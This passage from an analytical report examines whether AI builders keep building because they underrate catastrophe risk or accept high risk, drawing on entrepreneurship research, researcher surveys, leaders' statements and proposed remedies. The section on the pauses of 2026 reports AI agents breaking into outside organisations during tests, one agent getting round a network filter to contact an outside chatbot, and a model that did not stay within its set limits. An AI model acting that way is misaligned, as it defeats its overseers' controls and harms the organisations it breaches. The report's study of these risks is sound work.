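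Dell'Era and colleagues estimated how far optimism could explain why entrepreneurs earn less than standard theory predicts. In their model of the British economy, some people overrate their ability to run a firm. These optimists crowd out more capable realists, hire too many workers and push up wages, which lowers the earnings of entrepreneurs relative to employees. With realistic numbers, optimism accounts for more than half of the shortfall. Enjoyment of the work accounts for at most a quarter in a similar model. Optimism could therefore be a large part of the explanation, but the main model assumes that nobody minds risk, so it doesn't test optimism against differences in risk tolerance.

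### Physically dangerous jobs

In studies of dangerous work, it is also hard to separate beliefs about risk from appetite for it. Viscusi and Hersch (2001), in *Cigarette Smokers as Job Risk Takers*, used smoking as a sign of willingness to accept danger. Smokers tended to work in riskier jobs than non-smokers but received less extra pay for the risk. They also had more injuries than the risk of their jobs would predict, and Viscusi and Hersch argue that employers therefore make them worse offers. Smokers' presence in riskier jobs looks like selection by risk appetite, but people who underrate the danger of smoking may also underrate the danger of their work.

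DeLeire and Levy (2004), in *Worker Sorting and the Risk of Death on the Job*, compared people with more and less to lose. They found that single mothers and single fathers, who have an especially strong reason to stay alive because they are raising children alone, were the most averse to jobs with a high risk of death. There is no obvious reason why single parents should know more about accident rates than other people, so they probably avoid these jobs because death would be a greater loss, which means a higher L and a lower threshold. Family circumstances should matter much less in AI, where the risk is shared and single parents can't protect their children by refusing the job.

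### How far the evidence carries to AI researchers

For business founders, the evidence favours optimism over risk tolerance. Researchers have found founders to be optimistic on several quite different measures. Evidence of risk tolerance is strongest where the measure could also reflect optimism, and it mostly weakens when experimenters state the odds and pay participants according to their choices, though entrepreneurs still differ a little from managers in loss aversion. This is a judgement about a messy literature, and Åstebro and colleagues find no single explanation for the whole puzzle.

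AI company founders most closely resemble these business founders. If they share the usual pattern, they will be optimistic mostly about their own company's safety, and asking them only about the danger of AI in general would not reveal this. Their estimates of the general danger may also be less realistic than the estimates of business failure made by the founders Xu and Ruef studied, who could watch other companies close.

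Salaried researchers are less like business founders, since they don't usually put their savings into the company, but tolerance for financial risk can still affect which job an employee takes. In *Risk Aversion, Occupation Choice, and Earnings Dynamics*, Choi (2024) studied 4,906 Americans who had answered questions about imaginary jobs. One question offered a choice between their current family income for life and an even chance of doubling it or losing a third of it. The most cautious people tended to work in occupations with steadier but lower pay, and the boldest earned 11% more over their careers than the most cautious.

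Choi's workers bore the risk of unstable pay themselves. When people bear less of a risk, their tolerance for it should affect their choices less, and a German reform of 2008 offers some evidence of this. The reform made it cheaper to set up a company with limited liability, which protects an owner's personal wealth if the business fails. Hochmuth and colleagues estimate that it roughly halved the effect of risk tolerance on who became self-employed, as more cautious people entered. An AI researcher on a good salary is better protected from business failure than the owner of a limited company, and taking the job adds almost nothing to her own risk of dying in a catastrophe. We would therefore learn very little about why she joined from her response to a €300 lottery.

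Her optimism could matter more, since it could both lower her p and raise her t, as liking a technology can. But the confidence Camerer and Lovallo found was about beating rivals, and an ordinary employee has less reason than a founder to think that success depends on her own talent.

A larger limitation is that neither these experiments nor the studies of dangerous jobs measure how much risk a person would accept on everyone else's behalf. Participants in the experiments risked their own money, and the workers risked their own bodies.

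## What is known about the people who build AI

Researchers know less about AI builders than about entrepreneurs, and the closest comparison with the public covers academics rather than builders. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to each judge 15 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, picked at random from a set of 71. Some of the 71 were mundane, such as AI driving cars or becoming humorous, and a few were extreme, such as AI destroying humanity.

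Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100% to +100%.

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2% | 12.7% |
| Risk | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Benefit | 15.3% | −5.2% |
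| Overall value | −4.0% | −19.7% |

These percentages are positions on a scale, so a risk rating of 19.3% doesn't mean a 19.3% chance of harm. The two risk ratings differ by about 0.4 points on the original six-point scale.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much weight people give to risk when they judge AI overall. Among the public, an extra 10 points of perceived risk went with an overall rating 3.6 points lower (coefficient −0.361), compared with 2.0 points lower among the experts (−0.195). The experts both saw less risk and gave it less weight. This looks like both channels, because a low risk rating resembles a low p and a low weight on risk resembles a high t.

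The coefficients allow a rough comparison between the effects of how much risk each group sees and how much weight it gives that risk. Perceived risk lowers the public's overall rating of AI by 12.5 points (0.361 × 34.7) and the experts' by 3.8 (0.195 × 19.3). It would lower the experts' rating by 6.8 points if they saw as much risk as the public but kept their own weight, and by 7.0 if they kept their own risk rating but used the public's weight. The two differences therefore contribute about equally to the gap between the groups, though the even split depends on where the scale puts its zero.

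Perceived benefit matters more than either. It adds 9.5 points to the experts' overall rating and takes 3.7 off the public's. (These differences add up to more than the gap in the table because the experts' ratings start from a lower baseline in the model.) A larger expected benefit also raises t, so these experts may differ from the public mostly in being more optimistic about what AI will do for people.

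### Why a weight on risk is not a threshold

Brauner and colleagues didn't ask anyone at what probability of catastrophe they would stop. An expert could give risk little weight because she expects engineers to fix whatever goes wrong, so a low weight may reflect a low estimate of the risk. The risk rating also covers only danger to the participant. Brauner and colleagues asked about danger to society too, but dropped that question from their analysis because the answers so closely tracked those about personal danger.

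The responses to the statements about catastrophe differ from the averages. The experts rated the likelihood of AI destroying humanity at −76.0%, against −19.8% for the public, and the value of that outcome at −80.8%, against −43.4%. The paper's text describes the public as more negative here, but the averages in its table show the reverse. The experts also thought it less likely that humans would lose control of AI, at −24.2% against 18.1%, and disliked the idea slightly more. On these two statements the experts resemble Ann, who thinks catastrophe very unlikely and would hate it, and they show no sign of minding extinction less than other people do.

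Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so those averages are rough. The public's rating for the destruction of humanity is also strangely mild, which suggests some people answered quickly or avoided the ends of the scale.

People who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit in it, but the correlation was weaker among experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). Experts may know enough to judge risk and benefit separately. The selection on two traits described earlier could also weaken the link, if people who see great danger in AI stay in the field only when they also see great benefit.

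The sample limits how far these results apply to people who build frontier AI. Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 researchers, some from their own networks, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 whose answers they used, 77 were in Germany and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI. The experts were also much younger than the public sample and mostly men, and the regressions don't adjust for age or sex. If young men worry less about technology in general, some of the gap between the experts and the public is due to age and sex rather than AI expertise.

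### What AI researchers say about extinction

Other surveys ask AI researchers directly for the probability of catastrophe. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

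AI Impacts published its fourth round in September 2026, from answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

The median doubled while the mean rose by only two points. People probably favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The mean was higher than the median in both rounds because a minority gave very high estimates. In the latest round, about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%.

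Half of these researchers put the risk at 10% or more and work in AI anyway. Most of them aren't building frontier systems, so this is weaker evidence of high thresholds than it would be if they all were. Portfolio reports that staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found the researchers it invited. Only a tenth of those invited replied.

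Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers object to the survey's framing and to its funding links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. But the wording of a question can greatly affect the answers. In the latest round, the typical researcher expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when all occupations could be automated, researchers gave 2098, which is 56 years later. Wording could presumably affect their estimates of the probability of extinction too.

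Risk estimates also depend on how people are invited to give them. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and the same may be true, to a lesser degree, of people who answer surveys about AI risk.

A survey can also find little concern if it doesn't ask for a probability. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that most of them are not concerned about that threat. This may not contradict the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher could put the probability of extinction at 10% when asked and still worry day to day about bias or fraud.

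Risk estimates also depend heavily on the kind of disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from mid-2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. Such an event would be terrible, but far short of a catastrophe as the entry rule uses the word.

### Surveys that ask about risk and pace

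Two surveys come closer to measuring both traits because they also included a question on how fast AI should advance. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on 103 AI researchers whom the news site Cybernews surveyed in October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the current pace. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

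Field surveyed 111 experts to compare industry with safety research. He asked when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The answers ranged from never to as fast as possible, and they varied with beliefs about control. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 for agreement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8.

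That pattern suggests that people who want to go faster mostly think the danger is small, as the low-estimate channel implies. But Field's industry respondents may be calm because they doubt that existing methods can produce AGI, and so see little reason to fear them. Asked whether those methods can produce AGI, they averaged 2.29, while safety researchers averaged 3.57. Frontier builders probably don't share that doubt, since someone who expects today's methods to stall is unlikely to found a company that bets billions on them.

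None of these surveys measures the highest probability of catastrophe a respondent would accept. A respondent's preferred pace of AI development doesn't reveal that threshold, since someone may want to slow down because they think catastrophe is likely or because they would accept only a small risk. None of the surveys has a representative sample of the people who build frontier AI.

### What leaders have said

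Without such a survey, this section relies on public statements by a few prominent people. The table lists statements quoted on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the explanation each statement seems to fit best.

| Person | Statement | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | high threshold, or trust in his own company's safety |
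| Elon Musk, xAI | AI is coming whether or not he takes part | AI will be built anyway |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance of extinction soon after human-level AI | high threshold, if he acts on the average |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | unclear |
| Richard Sutton, AI researcher | asks whether it would be so bad if AI replaced us | high threshold, because he sees a smaller loss |
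| Larry Page, Google | called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life | high threshold, because he sees a smaller loss |

Amodei followed his estimate by pointing out that it leaves a 75–90% chance of everything going fine. If he means this and follows the simple entry rule, he must think catastrophe is less than nine times as bad as success is good if the risk is 10%, and less than three times as bad if it is 25%. But the rule may not describe his choice, because he could have Cal's threshold and still run an AI company if he expects others to build AI less safely. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr reports that in September 2026 he called for slower development and independent evaluators, which is easier to explain if he dislikes the present odds. However, on Bostrom's figures even people with high thresholds can gain by waiting, so this doesn't settle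 what his threshold is.

Musk said that he held back from AI for years, then realised that it would happen with or without him and decided "I'd rather be a participant". This is almost exactly Cal's reasoning when he is certain that others will build. Musk also saw a private benefit, saying that even if AI turned out badly he would like to be alive to see it. But in the same remarks he said AI would most likely be good. He gave a reason of each kind, and he may not know himself which mattered most.

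Legg's range of 5% to 50% is so wide that he could fall on either side of most thresholds. If he thought every figure in it equally likely, his overall estimate would be 27.5%, and under the simple rule he would build only if his threshold were higher than that. The former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team gave an even wider range, 10% to 90%, although he worked on making AI safe.

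Altman wrote his warning shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. He ranked threats without giving a probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could agree with him if she thought nuclear war and pandemics were less likely to end humanity. We can infer almost nothing about his p from the warning, and even less about his t.

Sutton and Page are the clearest cases of high risk appetite, though theirs seems to come from how they count the loss rather than from a taste for gambling. In an invented example, someone with Ann's values thinks extinction is nineteen times as bad as success is good, so she would accept a risk of up to 5%. If she comes to believe that a civilisation of AIs would preserve nine-tenths of what extinction would destroy, the loss falls to 1.9 times the value of success, and she would accept a risk of up to about 34%.

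That belief is partly a claim about facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agree that never building minds smarter than ours would be a tragedy, but they think Sutton and Page wrongly assume that greater intelligence brings greater goodness. Someone with Sutton's view might become as cautious as Ann if shown that the successors would care about nothing worthwhile. The evidence for Page's position is also second-hand, from an account of his quarrel with Musk.

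None of the six denies the danger outright, but others, such as Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, consider the risk low. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that he thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and fears centralised control of AI more. A list of famous statements will contain few people like him, because a builder who says AI might kill everyone is more quotable than one who says it won't.

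### Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation

Yudkowsky and Soares know some of these people and offer several explanations, the first of which is self-persuasion. They say engineers have often harmed themselves with their own inventions, as Thomas Midgley did when he poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. They add that founders tend to overrate their chances of success, and that the people who expected aligning a superintelligence to be difficult did not found OpenAI in 2015. In this report's terms, that is selection by low risk estimates, with wishful thinking helping to keep the estimates low.

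The examples Yudkowsky and Soares give are ambiguous. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. He may have been an enthusiast who made a fatal mistake, as they say, or he may have known that rocket engines explode and thought the work worth the risk. Their examples also leave out engineers who judged a danger correctly and survived.

Yudkowsky and Soares's second explanation is habituation, which affects how much risk people will accept. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and Amodei's lower figure of 10% is ten thousand times that limit. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI researchers have grown used to such numbers by trading them in casual conversation at work.

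Bridge engineers can meet their safety standard at a reasonable cost, and a town that rejects a dangerous bridge can have a safe one instead. No one can yet offer a superintelligence with a 1-in-100,000 risk, so comparing AI researchers with bridge engineers doesn't prove that the researchers have unusual values. Anaesthesia is a better parallel, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote. For more than two decades, it killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients, and anaesthetists seem to have accepted this because surgery was even riskier. Simple monitoring standards later helped cut deaths a hundredfold. The anaesthetists presumably cared about their patients all along. If AI researchers are like them, their seemingly high risk threshold may be little more than the figure their colleagues are used to.

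A third explanation is that some builders don't fully believe the risk estimates they quote, so their real estimates would be lower. Yudkowsky and Soares notice that people who predict the end of the world often show no grief or horror, and guess that these people talk this way partly to sound visionary.

Calmness is weak evidence for this, though, because Ben puts the chance of success at four in five and nobody can stay horrified for years. Besides making jokes, builders have publicly acknowledged the risk. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Altman, Anthropic's Daniela Amodei and Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim among those who signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Insider.gr reports that Altman has since told his staff he is open to slowing down. Critics can reply that signing a statement is easy and that being open to slowing down commits Altman to nothing.

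Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't matter exactly how each executive arrived at his beliefs, because people have always done self-destructive things that bring money and praise in the short term. They are right that we can predict the race without knowing the motives, since Ann and Ben both meet the entry rule. But someone who wanted to change the builders' minds would need to know whether they were more like Ann or Ben.

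### The employee letter

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI if the risks outpace human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). A copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

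This resembles the test for telling Cal from Ben, which was whether someone inside the industry would vote for an enforceable worldwide ban. It is weaker because the signatories asked for a way to slow down if things go wrong, which all three could want. Ann and Ben would want it in case the risk rose past their thresholds, and Cal would want it most, since he thinks the risk is already too high.

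Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 500 are like Ann, 300 are like Ben, and 200 are like Cal and joined because they think AI will be built anyway. If 20% of the Anns, 30% of the Bens and 80% of the Cals sign, 160 of the 350 signatories are Cals. Knowing that an employee signed then raises the chance that they are a Cal from 20% to 46%, but most signatories are still Anns and Bens.

So the letter is good evidence that many people at AI companies take the danger seriously, and some evidence that many of them feel trapped in a race. An engineer who thinks resigning on her own would change nothing can sensibly keep her job and ask for an international agreement, which would also bind her employer's rivals. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. An employee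 who agreed with that expert could sign the letter and still expect AI to be built.

We can't tell how common these views are without knowing how many employees had the chance to sign. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers, or never read the letter. The letter came out the same month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, so some signatories may have taken their jobs with low risk estimates and become alarmed only that summer.

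### People who leave and people who stay

Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned in September 2026. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", which is also Cal's complaint about Ben.

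Coxon said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid. If he is right, these executives give public estimates of the risk that are lower than what they believe. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect instead that people's public estimates are higher than the ones they act on. Each account could be true of some people.

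He also contrasted his two employers. Many people at OpenAI, he said, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them but are locked in a race to get there first. If he is right, OpenAI's staff are mostly Anns, and Anthropic's are mostly people who think AI will be built anyway. This is the impression of one man who had just decided to leave, but a survey of staff could check it.

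Some of his colleagues agreed with him about the danger and stayed. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, publicly backed Coxon's concern and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. If Coxon's estimate is similar, the estimates can't explain why he left and Hubinger didn't. Hubinger may accept more risk. A simpler explanation is that Hubinger works on making AI safe, so he can believe that staying lowers the risk, while Coxon's work made the models more capable.

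People who haven't just resigned also worry about AI. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He gave no number there, and "meaningful" could describe 2% or 40%.

People who resign could nonetheless provide the best available measure of t, because their choices set both a lower and an upper limit on it. If someone joined when she put the risk at 3% and left when she put it at 15%, her threshold lies between the two, provided that it stayed the same and that she left because of the risk. An interviewer would have to ask what she believed on both dates and whether she had ever thought that her leaving would make a difference.

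## Remedies that change risk estimates

If the true risk of catastrophe is 20%, better information would stop Ann but not Ben, who already believes that figure.

The economists Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) report the cleanest test of such a remedy in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*. They asked more than 300 chemical plant workers how dangerous their jobs were, then showed each worker the warning label for one of four chemicals and said this chemical would replace the ones he worked with. The four included baking soda, which is harmless, and chloroacetophenone, an industrial chemical that makes the eyes water. Viscusi (1996), in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, gives the average answers, with pay in 1982 dollars.

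| Label | Workers | Yearly injury risk, before | Yearly injury risk, after | Extra yearly pay demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking soda | 31 | 12% | 6% | $0 |
| Chloroacetophenone | 106 | 10% | 18% | $1,919 |
| Asbestos | 102 | 9% | 26% | $2,996 |
| TNT | 96 | 10% | 31% | $5,158 |

In the TNT group, 73% said they would quit if they got no extra pay.

Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives about $24,000 per expected injury for chloroacetophenone, $18,000 for asbestos and $25,000 for TNT. These rates are fairly similar, and Viscusi finds them comparable to what American workers receive for real job risks. So the labels changed how dangerous the workers thought the job was, but seem to have had much less effect on how much pay they wanted for a given risk. In the entry rule, this corresponds to a change in p with t roughly constant.

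Workers with different attitudes to danger would respond differently to the same label. Viscusi reports that smokers who don't wear seat belts receive about $26,100 in extra pay per expected injury, compared with $83,200 for non-smokers who do. At those rates, a label that adds 21 percentage points of risk, as the TNT label did, would lead the first group to ask for about $5,500 and the second for about $17,500. An employer who offered $6,000 would keep the smokers, even though both groups believed the label. (Smokers may also receive worse job offers, so the gap probably overstates the difference in boldness.)

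Workers do leave dangerous jobs, though fewer may quit than say they would. In *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market*, Viscusi attributes a third of the quit rate in manufacturing to workers who learn about a job's risks and find the pay too low. *Effect of hazard warning on workers' attitudes and risk taking behavior* (Farid and Lirtzman, 1991), a similar label experiment in Egyptian chemical firms, also found that workers who saw more danger wanted more pay and were more inclined to leave.

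Those workers were protecting themselves, whereas an AI builder mostly endangers other people, so doctors are a closer match. In 1963 drug companies began to warn doctors that the antibiotic tetracycline stained young children's permanent teeth. According to Viscusi, prescriptions for children aged eight and under fell steeply from that year, while prescriptions for everyone else didn't taper off until about 1972. The doctors changed their behaviour even though the risk was to their patients. But an AI builder who stops may give up a career, which is much more than a doctor gives up by switching antibiotics.

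A warning also has to contain something new. An American campaign to promote seat belts raised their use from 11.3% to only 13.9% in two years, against a target of 25%. Viscusi argues that reminders and browbeating don't work because people learn nothing from them. If he is right, another open letter about extinction will do little to change the risk estimates of builders who signed the last one.

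### How much evidence would stop Ann or Ben

Evidence that the risk is above 20% can still change Ben's mind, and it may even stop him before it stops Ann.

Suppose a test of an AI system gives an alarming result that is r times as likely if the technology is heading for catastrophe as it is if all will go well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, then multiplies each person's odds of catastrophe by r. Ann starts at odds of 1 to 99 (1%) and stops building when they pass 1 to 19 (5%), so the result stops her only if r exceeds about 5.2. Ben starts at 1 to 4 (20%) and stops when his odds pass 1 to 2 (33%), so it stops him if r exceeds 2. If r is 3, Ann's estimate rises to 2.9% and she keeps building, while Ben's rises to 43% and he stops.

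Stopping Ann takes stronger evidence because she starts further below her threshold. She may therefore need a reason to doubt her original 1% estimate, and other people's estimates could provide that reason.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues proposed the principle of conformity as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Under this principle, each person should reduce her chance of going ahead alone until the group as a whole is no longer biased towards action. They describe three ways to do this.

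The simplest remedy is for everyone to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. Sharing can be slow and costly, the people involved may not know who the others are, and the information is sometimes dangerous to spread. People who have read the same evidence can also still disagree.

The second remedy is for each person to correct her own estimate, as a careful bidder does in an auction. Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people can't disagree if they start from the same beliefs, know each other's current estimates, and know that everyone is rational. The theorem doesn't apply to Van den Steen's agents, because they start from different beliefs.

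The third remedy is to defer to the group in action while keeping one's own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would help, because tall people are no more likely than others to overrate a venture. A majority vote works better because one wild estimate can't decide the outcome on its own. In the earlier log-odds example, the chance that at least one of ten actors would build was 92%. If building required six of the ten votes, the chance would be about 1%.

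Only the first two methods change p. Under the third, Ann still puts the risk at 1% but accepts that she has lost the vote. A large group of microbiologists in America did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

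A vote wouldn't restrain a group of Bens, though. If all ten actors accepted risks of up to 33%, they would almost certainly vote to build, and by their own standards they should. A single Ben among more cautious people might not accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on whether to cool the planet, one of which intends to go ahead regardless. They suggest that the others might fairly deny it a vote, but that wouldn't stop it either.

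### Averaging the forecasts

Instead of voting, people could combine their risk estimates into a single forecast that they all use. Whether this would stop Ann depends on how they combine them. The ordinary average of her 1% and Ben's 20% is 10.5%, well above her limit. Forecasters also average log-odds, which gives 4.8%, low enough for her to continue.

Either forecast makes Ben more eager to build. His expected gain is (1 − 3p)G, so it rises from 0.40G to about 0.69G at a risk of 10.5% and to about 0.86G at 4.8%. At 4.8% even Cal would start to build, because his limit is 5%. Pooling raises low estimates but also lowers high ones, so it could increase the number of people who build.

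When experts disagree about a risk, people sometimes give more weight to the higher estimate. Viscusi describes an experiment in which two experts gave different figures for the risk of nerve disease from air pollution. When the figures were 110 and 240 cases per million, people treated the risk as equivalent to 191, above the midpoint of 175. If Ann reacted in the same way, she would lean towards the more worried experts. But she might not, because she has a great deal to gain from AI, while the people in the experiment had nothing to gain from the pollution.

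The result also depends on who contributes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters spent months predicting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Specialists and generalist forecasters still disagreed widely at the end, so Ann would have gotten a different number from a pool of specialists than from a pool of generalists.

### Debate between the worried and the unworried

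The Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Twenty-two people took part in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The concerned participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent tournament records, gave 0.12%.

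Neither group moved substantially towards the other. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that settling one of the top questions would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one.

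This is partly because a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% starts from odds of about 1 to 832. Even if her threshold for stopping were as low as Ann's 5%, she would stop building only after seeing evidence about 44 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

The two sides were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights the sceptics' long-run worry. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about timing, though the thousand-year question also covered a wider range of harms. Builders who expect the danger to come centuries from now have little reason to stop today.

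The sample was small, at twenty-two people, and they had all agreed to spend weeks on the other side's arguments. Builders whose careers depend on the answer would probably change their risk estimates even less.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do some specific harmful thing, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. Like a hazard label, it can give a builder new information about her product. But the TNT label warned of a known danger, while an evaluation measures only what a system can do. Ann may accept that a model can hack into banks and still put the risk of catastrophe at 1% because she trusts her company's safeguards, so her r is close to 1.

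She may also discount an alarming result because she doesn't want to believe it. A result with an r of 8 should raise her estimate to 7.5% and stop her. If she gives it half its proper weight in log-odds, her estimate rises only to 2.8%. Some of the Canadian inventors described earlier likewise ignored advice they had paid for.

A series of reassuring results can mislead people too. Suppose a test always passes a safe technology but also passes a dangerous one 70% of the time. One pass lowers Cal's estimate of the danger from 20% to about 15%. If five successive models pass and he treats the results as independent, his estimate falls to about 4% and he starts to build. But if all five models share the same blind spot in the test, the last four passes add no information, and his estimate should still be about 15%. The first clear sign of danger might then be an accident, which may come too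 late to help.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have already survived accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) then reported that Anthropic had found similar break-ins dating back to April.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in training its latest models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got round a network filter during training and contacted an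 outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then paused all other training and tool use by its most capable models. Within days, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model that had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

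The timing of these decisions fits either a response to evidence or a response to outside pressure. OpenAI's September pause came within days of the incident in its own training run, and delaying a new model costs money, so the pause looks like a response to evidence. But the companies were also under pressure. Hugging Face had made the July attack public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that American regulators were investigating both companies even before OpenAI came forward. A Senate investigation began in September, too late to explain the August pauses unless executives saw it coming.

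The companies could also have learned something without changing their minds about catastrophe. An executive may now expect more break-ins and still put the risk of extinction at 1%. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it classed the hacking ability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical", a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached, and two days later it began releasing the model. These decisions are much more likely to have come from people who thought one training run unsafe until they fixed its safeguards than from people who had come to think the whole venture too dangerous.

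We also can't tell from the pauses whether executives are more like Ann or Ben. Suppose a short pause for repairs would cut anyone's estimate of the risk by a tenth. Ben's estimate would fall from 20% to 18%, raising his expected gain by 0.06G, while Ann's would fall from 1% to 0.9%, raising hers by only 0.02G. Ben would therefore accept a longer delay than Ann. Estimates collected from staff in June and again in September would be better evidence of whether they had changed their minds.

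### Hiring people who are worried

A company could raise its staff's average risk estimate by hiring people who already think the danger is high. But many such people won't apply, which leaves the work to those who worry less.

In the log-odds example, 77% of people put the risk above 5%. If five people drawn at random from the whole group voted on whether to build, they would reject it about 92% of the time. Each person's refusal to work in AI may be sensible on its own, but if everyone who put the risk above 5% refused, all five voters would come from the remaining 23% and would approve it every time.

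In 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker where he had worked since 2019, to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He sees substantial existential risks and supports restraint in developing more powerful systems, but he argues, with some uncertainty, that working inside a leading company may be the most useful thing he can do for AI safety. Cal reasons the same way when he expects others to build anyway and thinks he can lower the risk by joining.

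A worried employee may stop worrying, or may hesitate to act on the worry. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith says he will arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see Anthropic's shares lose value, but he admits "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader reasonably asked why he was taking shares at all, since someone who may have to call further training unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by doing so. Someone whose $2 million in shares would halve in value after a bad safety report has a $1 million incentive to find the report unconvincing.

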